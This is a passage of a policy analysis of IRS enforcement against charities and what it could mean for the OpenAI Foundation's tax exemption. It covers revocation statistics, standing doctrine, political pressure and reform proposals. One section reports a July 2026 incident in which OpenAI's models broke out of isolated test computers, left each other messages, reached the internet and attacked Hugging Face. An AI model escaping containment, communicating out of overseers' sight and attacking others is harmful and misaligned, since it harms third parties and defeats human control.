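The IRS revokes tens of thousands of exemptions a year, almost all automatically, because the organization filed no return for three years in a row. Many of these organizations have probably stopped operating. Revocation after an examination, the only kind that could follow from inurement or private benefit, is very rare. The table uses TIGTA's figures.

| Fiscal year | Staff overseeing exempt organizations | Automatic revocations | Revocations after examination |
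|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 550 | 35,868 | 94 |
| 2022 | 541 | 57,922 | 53 |
| 2023 | 496 | 59,378 | 141 |
| 2024 | 646 | 66,267 | 87 |
| 2025 | 868 | 56,932 | 44 |

Even the last column overstates how often the IRS punishes misconduct. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Accomplishments Letter*, by Killen and Choi, who ran the IRS division responsible for exempt organizations, breaks down the 87 cases from 2024 by issue. Of these, 51 involved failure to meet operational requirements and 47 involved failure to meet filing requirements, with some involving both. Inurement and private benefit would normally fall under operational requirements, but the letter doesn't count them separately.

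The IRS also seldom refuses to grant an exemption. In 2025 it approved 121,913 applications from 501(c)(3) organizations and disapproved 117. Another 15,513 ended for other reasons, such as a withdrawal or an incomplete application. So Yorba, the free software group that the IRS refused, either was very unlucky or had a very unusual application.

No published figure shows how many cases the IRS has brought under section 4958, the penalty tax on insiders who take too much from a charity. The closest figure is for Form 4720, on which insiders report the tax. The IRS examined 188 of these forms in 2025, but the form also covers the private foundation taxes and the tax on pay above $1 million, so the number involving section 4958 was probably much lower. Few cases have produced a court decision. The IRS won *Farr* and *Fumo* but lost *Caracci*.

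### Staff before and after the 2025 cuts

The table shows 868 people overseeing exempt organizations in 2025, but many of them were about to leave. TIGTA reports that 723 employees, about 32 percent of the whole division, took resignation offers or otherwise left between January 2025 and January 2026, and the 2025 figures still include them. TIGTA doesn't say how many of the 723 worked on exempt organizations. If that group lost the same share as the division, about 590 people would remain, slightly more than in 2021.

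The loss of experience may matter more than the total. A separate TIGTA report (2026) found that about 33 percent of the IRS's revenue agents, who conduct audits, had left by January 2026. The division had hired 720 revenue agents in 2024, and it gave new employees simpler cases while they trained. An audit of a charity that co-owns a company with Microsoft would need more experienced agents.

PBS News' *Watchdog warns Trump's budget bill could complicate 2026 tax filing season* (2025) links the IRS job losses to the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led. Musk, the most determined opponent of OpenAI's restructuring, therefore helped shrink the agency best placed to examine it.

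The remaining staff have other priorities. The accounting firm EY (2026) lists the IRS's examination targets for fiscal 2026, which include hospitals, groups that pay college athletes, tax-advantaged bonds, and fraud. Charities that control technology companies are not on the list, but the IRS can still examine one in response to a complaint.

Hospitals are the one large group that Congress requires the IRS to review regularly, at least once every three years. The results suggest that regular review accomplishes little if it's shallow. IRS employees fill out a survey about each hospital using public information, without contacting it. They referred 73 hospitals for examination in 2021 and 64 in 2022. In 2023 the IRS cut the survey from 207 questions to 17, and referrals fell to zero. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) also reports that hospitals have become more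 familiar with the rules, but this can hardly explain such a sudden drop.

### How a case proceeds

A case can start with the IRS's own analysis of returns or with a complaint from the public, which the IRS calls a referral. It then goes through some or all of these steps:

1. **Referral.** People have traditionally complained on Form 13909, though the IRS now directs them to an online tip page. Killen and Choi's division receives more than 10,000 referrals a year, and employees have had to read and sort each one. The IRS has been testing machine learning models to discard the useless ones and rank the rest.
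2. **Examination.** An agent asks the charity for records and interviews its staff. If the law is unclear, the agent can ask the IRS's lawyers for advice, as happened in the Mozilla audit.
3. **Outcome.** The IRS can close the case without changes, assess a tax, or propose to revoke the exemption. It can also sign a closing agreement, a binding contract in which the charity typically pays something and promises to change its practices in return for keeping its exemption.
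4. **Appeal.** A charity that disagrees with a proposed revocation usually has 30 days to take it to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals.
5. **Court.** After a final revocation, the charity has 90 days to sue under section 7428. It can choose the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Section 7428 also lets a charity challenge a decision that it is a private foundation. That classification could matter to OpenAI as much as its exemption. An insider who the IRS says owes the penalty tax contests it separately, as the Sta-Home family did in *Caracci*.

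IRS enforcement is slow. The Mozilla Foundation's case took more than four years from the start of the audit to the settlement, even though it never went to court.

### Why outsiders seldom learn the result

Section 6103 of the tax code makes taxpayer information confidential, including whether the IRS is examining a taxpayer. The IRS used to acknowledge complaints but, according to its guidance at the time, could tell the people who filed them nothing more. It now states that it does not send even an acknowledgment, so an organization that files a complaint about OpenAI will not learn from the IRS whether anyone read it.

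The law requires the IRS to publish the names of charities that lose their exemptions, but audits that found nothing and most closing agreements stay private unless the charity discloses them. Mozilla's audit is public only because Mozilla reported it. The public record therefore makes the IRS look less active than it is.

Congress also has limited access to taxpayers' files. The tax committees can ask for them, but the House Oversight Committee, which is investigating conflicts of interest at OpenAI, would need special authorization from the House. The committee's letter to Altman didn't mention the IRS.

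### Why outsiders cannot force the IRS to act

Someone who thinks the IRS is too lenient with a charity usually can't sue to make the agency stricter. Plaintiffs in federal court need standing, which means they must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged an IRS ruling that allowed hospitals to be charities while providing less free care. Hospitals had turned some of them away. The Supreme Court held that the patients lacked standing, because nobody could know whether the hospitals had turned them away because of the ruling. A hospital might also give up its exemption rather than treat more people for free, in which case winning the lawsuit wouldn't help the patients.

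In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), parents of Black public school students argued that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. The Court accepted that the parents had a serious interest in an integrated education for their children, but it thought the IRS's conduct was too weakly connected to segregation in the public schools to let the parents sue. If the private schools lost their exemptions, they might not change their policies, and the parents of their students might not move their children to public schools.

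A critic of OpenAI would have at least as much trouble. A former donor could argue that OpenAI betrayed its mission, but revoking the exemption wouldn't return the gift or restore the mission. A rival lab could argue that the exemption gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. That argument was stronger when the charity did the research itself, but OpenAI Group is now a taxable corporation that pays the same rate as its competitors.

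State attorneys general can't revoke a federal tax exemption, and California's attorney general left OpenAI's tax status to the IRS in 2025. The IRS therefore decides whether to revoke an exemption, but it isn't allowed to discuss the decision, and outsiders can't force it to act.

### What is known about OpenAI

The IRS has announced no examination, penalty or settlement involving OpenAI. Its only public decision about the charity is the 2016 letter that granted the exemption. The Midas Project's July 2025 complaint has had no public result, but section 6103 would probably keep any IRS action on it confidential.

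OpenAI could disclose an IRS examination itself, as Mozilla did, but it has not reported one. If the company goes public, its filings would have to describe any tax dispute important to investors. A dispute about the Foundation's own tax status might not meet that standard unless it threatened the Foundation's control of the company.

The lack of news is especially weak evidence about the recapitalization. The charity's return for 2025, the first to cover the deal, became public only around the start of December 2026, and the IRS could wait until 2028 or 2029 to examine it.

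### Why revocation after an examination is so rare

One explanation is a lack of resources. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* warned, well before the 2025 cuts, that the "depleted budgets of state and federal regulators" would make it hard for them to act effectively. A lack of resources explains why the IRS examines so few returns, but it explains less well why so few examinations end in revocation. The IRS had its smallest staff of the five years in 2023, when it revoked the most exemptions, and its largest in 2025, when it revoked the fewest. The delay between hiring and results explains some of this, because experienced agents had to train the new ones and cases can take years.

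OpenAI is also a single taxpayer with $167 billion, so even a much smaller IRS could assign a team to it. Finding people who can value an AI company would be harder.

Perhaps most charities simply obey the law. Darryll Jones similarly told Hetzner in 2024 that the priority of OpenAI's mission over profit was probably one reason nobody had heard of the IRS or an attorney general challenging the company. The IRS's examination results don't show whether most charities comply. In 2024, 74.5 percent of its examinations of exempt organizations led to a tax change, but the IRS chooses returns that look suspicious, and many of the problems it found that year involved a pandemic payroll credit that the organizations weren't eligible for.

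The same figures show that the IRS usually doesn't revoke a charity's exemption when it finds something wrong. In 2024 it examined 1,955 filings and proposed 87 revocations, about one for every 22 filings. Most errors don't justify revocation, and a charity facing it has a strong reason to settle.

The IRS also has good reason to settle, because revocation can hurt the people a charity serves. In 1999 the IRS threatened to revoke the exemption of the Bishop Estate, a multibillion-dollar Hawaiian charity that runs the Kamehameha Schools, unless its trustees left. A state court removed four of the five trustees that May, and the fifth resigned. The charity then signed a closing agreement with the IRS and kept its exemption.

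That is probably the best guide to what the IRS would do if it found a serious violation at a very large charity, and a count of revocations would miss it. So the low numbers are good evidence that OpenAI is unlikely to lose its exemption, but much weaker evidence that the IRS would let it keep operating in the same way.

### Harvard and the risk of political enforcement

The IRS could also act too readily, or for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 Harvard rejected the Trump administration's demands for changes to its admissions, hiring and governance. The administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding, and President Trump suggested the next day that Harvard should lose its tax exemption. In early May he announced that the government would take it away. He cited no IRS finding, and the IRS did not revoke the exemption in the months that followed.

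Several laws stand in the way of revoking an exemption by presidential order:

- Section 7217 makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer or to stop an audit. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to TIGTA.
- The First Amendment forbids the government to punish an organization for its views. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze on Harvard's research funding was illegal retaliation. The ruling didn't cover the tax exemption, but Harvard could make the same argument about it.
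- The IRS has to examine a charity and give it a chance to appeal before revoking its exemption, and the charity can then go to court under section 7428.

Section 7217 is weaker than it looks, because only the Justice Department, whose leaders the president appoints, could prosecute a violation. It's also unclear whether a social media post counts as a request to the IRS. The right to go to court is better protection, since a judge would want to see a legal reason for the revocation and the president's posts would be evidence against the government.

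The government can also change the rules for everyone. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court let the IRS deny tax exemption to schools that discriminated by race, because that discrimination violated established public policy. The IRS has proposed a rule under which as many as 18,000 private schools could lose their exemptions over race-based diversity policies, according to Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*. Section 7217 offers little protection against a general rule like this, because it covers requests about particular taxpayers.

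Sources disagree about whether politics has already affected ordinary audits. Fox Rothschild attributes the 2025 increase to the administration's focus on tax-exempt organizations, and thinks the administration's public statements show a shift toward left-leaning groups and those formed by political opponents. IRS managers told TIGTA that the increase came from new hires. Their explanation fits the timing well, since the IRS had hired hundreds of agents the year before. But the total number of audits doesn't show which organizations the IRS chose to examine, and section 6103 keeps their names secret.

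OpenAI could be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. Hetzner pointed out in November 2024 that Trump, then a close ally of Musk, was about to lead the government that could investigate OpenAI. There is no public sign that his administration has used the IRS against OpenAI. But the exemption has so many open legal questions that any administration would have a plausible reason to examine it, and OpenAI would struggle to prove a political motive.

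## What a tax penalty would change

If the IRS revoked the OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption and won in court, the foundation would still have the same directors, its shares in OpenAI and its power to choose the company's board. Tenenbaum, in *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status*, explains that a revoked charity remains a nonprofit corporation under state law, and that the IRS can't shut it down or take control of it. The main difference is that it has to pay corporate income tax.

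### Who pays for a revocation

The IRS's 1990 training text *Taxation of Revoked Tax-Exempt Organizations* says that a charity that loses its tax exemption owes tax on its business income and also on investment income previously excluded from the tax on unrelated business. For the Foundation, this would mainly be a tax on gains from its OpenAI shares, which probably have almost no tax basis (the cost a seller can subtract from the sale price).

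If the Foundation sold $10 billion of those shares, it would owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax and have $7.9 billion left for grants. To have $10 billion left, it would have to sell about $12.7 billion. A corporation can deduct gifts to charity only up to 10 percent of its taxable income, so the Foundation's grants would reduce the $2.1 billion tax by at most about $210 million. Selling the whole stake at its end-of-2025 value would cost about $29 billion in tax.

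Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would pay none of this tax. They would keep their gains even if the IRS had revoked the exemption because investors gained too much, while the people the Foundation planned to help would lose grant money. The Foundation would also owe the tax only when it sold shares, which would give it a reason to hold them and give less in grants.

A revocation could reach back to about 2019, but the nonprofit's investment income from 2020 to 2024 was only about $1.2 million, so the tax on it would be about $250,000. The October 2025 exchange is a bigger risk. If the nonprofit was already taxable then, the IRS could try to tax a gain of about $130 billion. The Foundation would probably have a good defense, because owners who together move a business into a corporation they control usually owe no tax when they make the transfer.

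The IRS's training text also describes Synanon, a drug rehabilitation group that became a church and made large payments to its founder. The IRS revoked Synanon's exemption in 1982, retroactive to 1977. Synanon then tried to deduct $3.6 million of executive pay from its taxable income. The Tax Court allowed only about $750,000 because the executives had paid themselves too much, so Synanon itself owed more tax.

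### Past and future gifts

The IRS's *Results of Revocation of IRC 501(c)(3) Organizations* states that donors can generally keep deductions for gifts made before the IRS announces that it has revoked a charity's tax exemption. The IRS can deny the deduction to a donor who knew about the conduct that led to the revocation, or was partly responsible for it, so a director who had also donated might lose the deduction.

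The charity doesn't usually owe tax on the gifts either. The Tax Court made an exception for Synanon, which had misled its donors, but the IRS thought the exception applied only where there was something like fraud.

Future gifts would no longer be reliably deductible. If the Foundation went to court, individuals could still deduct small gifts, up to about $1,000, until the court ruled against it, according to Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta's *What Happens if Georgia c3 Loses Its Status* (2026). That could take years. Hamilton, an accountant, describes a church that lost its exemption in 2018 and waited until October 2025 for a decision. The IRS can assess the charity's taxes in the meantime, as it warned in a letter reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Revokes Trust's Exempt Status*.

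Losing small gifts would hardly hurt a charity that received $4,433 in 2024, but losing large ones might, because donors with valuable stock to give would have a strong tax reason to choose another charity.

### Why the assets stay charitable

Revoking the Foundation's tax exemption would not let its directors divide up its $167 billion. *Federalization of the Law of Charity* (2014) explains that state law decides whether a charity's directors behaved properly. That law would still apply if the Foundation lost its exemption. The Foundation's governing documents would still limit what it could do with its money, and the attorneys general could still enforce those limits.

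The Foundation could also try to become exempt again. The Council on Foundations' *Losing Tax-Exempt Status* (2025) lists options including stopping the activity that caused the problem and reapplying, or transferring the assets to another charity and dissolving. A transfer could be expensive for an organization with such large untaxed gains, because a Treasury regulation generally taxes a corporation that transfers substantially all its assets to an exempt organization as if it had sold them. The rule doesn't apply to a former charity that regains its exemption within three years, so reapplying would be safer.

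### Insider penalties and closing agreements

The penalty tax on excess benefits is much better targeted, because it requires an insider who took too much to repay the excess to the charity. But the tax can't recover money from an outside investor, and it doesn't change how the lab is run.

A closing agreement could change how the lab is run. The IRS could leave the exemption in place if the Foundation agreed to appoint more directors who have no seat on the company's board, or to require those directors' approval for any deal with an executive's other companies.

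The states have already tried something similar. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI in 2025. One required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to that seat in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the for-profit company's board as well.

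The states published their agreements with OpenAI, so outsiders can check its conduct against them. An IRS closing agreement would normally be confidential, so the public might never learn what OpenAI had promised or whether it had complied.

### Whether the tax rules follow the mission

A tax penalty can protect OpenAI's mission only if a tax rule applies when OpenAI departs from that mission. The table covers five changes that critics have objected to.

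| Change | Main tax rule | What the IRS would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Closing its models | Research regulation | Can the public get the results? |
| Dropping "safely" from its return | Accurate reporting | Is the return true? |
| Removing the profit caps | Private benefit and inurement | Did the charity get fair value? |
| Restoring Altman in 2023 | Control of a joint venture | Could the board use its powers? |
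| Handling of the July 2026 security incident | None directly | – |

Closing the models is the best match, but it shows a problem with the rule. Jones divides OpenAI's mission into openness and safety. He compares openness to making a cure available to everyone, and safety to delaying the cure until its developers are sure they aren't releasing a virus. The research regulation rewards only openness. A lab that published a dangerous training method could qualify as a scientific organization more easily than one that kept the method secret.

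Dropping "safely" from a charity's stated purpose has almost no tax effect, because making sure AI benefits all of humanity is about as charitable without that word.

Tax law is concerned with whether the Foundation received enough in exchange for the profit caps. If it had received another $98 billion of shares, which is the shortfall in the simple model of the exchange, most of the tax objection would disappear, but the caps would still be gone. Not For Private Gain treats the caps as a limit on investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. More shares for the charity would only partly replace that limit.

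Altman's return in 2023 raises questions about both effective control and the rules on insiders. In its letter to Altman, the House committee noted that the board had known little about his personal investments, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Directors who don't know what an executive owns can't properly approve deals with his companies. The same thing would matter less for the exemption today, because the business is now a corporation.

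### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated computers on which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who responded to a related outage in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

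The Foundation's safety committee is supposed to oversee this kind of risk. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, and that no public evidence shows that the committee has dedicated staff.

Some evidence also suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and had met no resistance. His testimony is more useful than another description of the committee's legal rights, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed what it lost by delaying the models.

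It's hard to find a tax rule that the committee could have broken. ICNL's *Evolving Threats to the Tax-Exempt Status of 501(c)(3) Nonprofits* (2025) explains that a charity can lose its exemption for illegal activities or for violating fundamental public policy. The IRS investigated whether Synanon, for example, had a policy of terror and violence. Poor supervision of a separate company's experiments is much less serious. Revocation would also take money from a charity that funds work on AI safety.

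California's attorney general responded under other laws, suing in November 2026 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company, and accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable money, as a tax would. But the state also wants an injunction that could require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

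### Whether the rules worked in advance

A tax rule can change behavior even if no one ever pays a penalty. Jones writes that OpenAI's nonprofit had to control the 2019 venture to keep its tax exemption, and that tax law also required freeing it from any duty to enrich investors. If he is right, the IRS influenced OpenAI's most important safeguards without opening an audit.

There is fairly good evidence that tax law shaped OpenAI's structure in 2019. The safeguards OpenAI described on its tax returns closely follow the 1998 hospital ruling, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Investors later wanted to remove the nonprofit's control, so it mattered to them. But even before OpenAI had investors, its founders wanted the mission to come first, and they might have chosen much the same structure without the tax rules.

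The evidence for 2025 is much weaker. OpenAI said it kept the nonprofit in control after talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general, and didn't mention the IRS. Tax law would have let the nonprofit sell its control at a fair price. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* reports The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI was preparing to drop safeguards it had promised the IRS, including putting the mission before profit. The company's directors now have to put the mission first only on safety and security. Once the business became a corporation, the nonprofit's exemption no longer clearly depended on the broader promise to put the mission before profit.

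Jones thought OpenAI would give up its exemption to satisfy investors. That would have been harder than he suggested, because a public charity can't simply resign its exempt status, according to the IRS's *Voluntary Relinquishing of Tax Exempt Status*. OpenAI instead removed the caps and kept the exemption.

Losing the exemption is a much larger financial threat now than it was before the recapitalization. In those years the exemption saved the nonprofit very little tax, although it could have saved a lot if the venture had become hugely profitable. Today it protects the Foundation from a potential $29 billion tax bill. That should make the directors careful about insider deals and about what they accept for the Foundation's shares, but it gives them little tax reason to supervise the safety of the models.

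### Proposals for reform

In a May 2026 opinion piece, *Don't let the OpenAI soap opera hide the precedent*, Oren Etzioni argues that other founders will copy OpenAI if a charity can turn into a corporation once its work becomes valuable. Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, calls for a federal case, with possible roles for the IRS, Congress's tax committees and the antitrust agencies. He discloses that he is a paid expert for the plaintiffs in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

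Etzioni is right that two attorneys general deciding not to object is a poor way to settle a national question. But he doesn't identify a tax rule that OpenAI broke, and the charity still exists and controls the company. Revoking the charity's tax exemption in a federal case would also penalize the organization he wants to protect.

More modestly, the IRS could publish a ruling on charities that share a technology company with investors, explaining how much control the charity needs and how it should value a claim on future profits. Founders would then know the rules before they raised money, instead of guessing from cases about hospitals. The main difficulty is that the IRS would need staff who understand these deals.

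Congress could also tax outside investors who receive more from a charity than they give. This would fix the worst feature of revocation, which is that it penalizes the charity instead of the investors who received the excess. But a charity can make a bad bargain honestly, a concern the Seventh Circuit raised in *United Cancer Council*. Investors who feared a tax whenever a deal turned out well for them would demand better terms from the charity.

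Some recent bills come close to the subject. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists a June 2026 Senate bill that would tax "systemically important AI activity", but the bill's title doesn't mention charities. In July the House Ways and Means Committee approved four bills on nonprofits. Two deal with foreign contributions, according to LeadingAge's *Four Bills on Tax-Exempt Organizations Advance Out of Ways and Means Committee* (2026), and EY (2026) describes another about charities that sponsor other groups' projects. The House Oversight Committee's investigation of Altman may lead to legislation on conflicts of interest and audits, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Such legislation would be closer to the problems at OpenAI than the other bills are.

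Stricter rules could discourage founders from using a charity. William Savitt, one of OpenAI's trial lawyers, argued in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that donations alone can't pay for some nonprofit missions. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a founder who expected to need billions of dollars could avoid all of these rules by starting an ordinary company.

Letting the IRS revoke exemptions for mission drift would be the most direct reform and probably the most dangerous. An official would have to decide what a charity's mission required, and the administration that threatened Harvard would supervise that official. Even a complaint can change a charity's behavior. Tenenbaum reports that an activist group asked the IRS in April 2025 to revoke the Gates Foundation's exemption over scholarships restricted by race, and the foundation changed the program within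 days. Narrower rules about prices, payouts and independent directors would miss some kinds of mission drift, but they would make it much harder for officials to punish a charity for its views.
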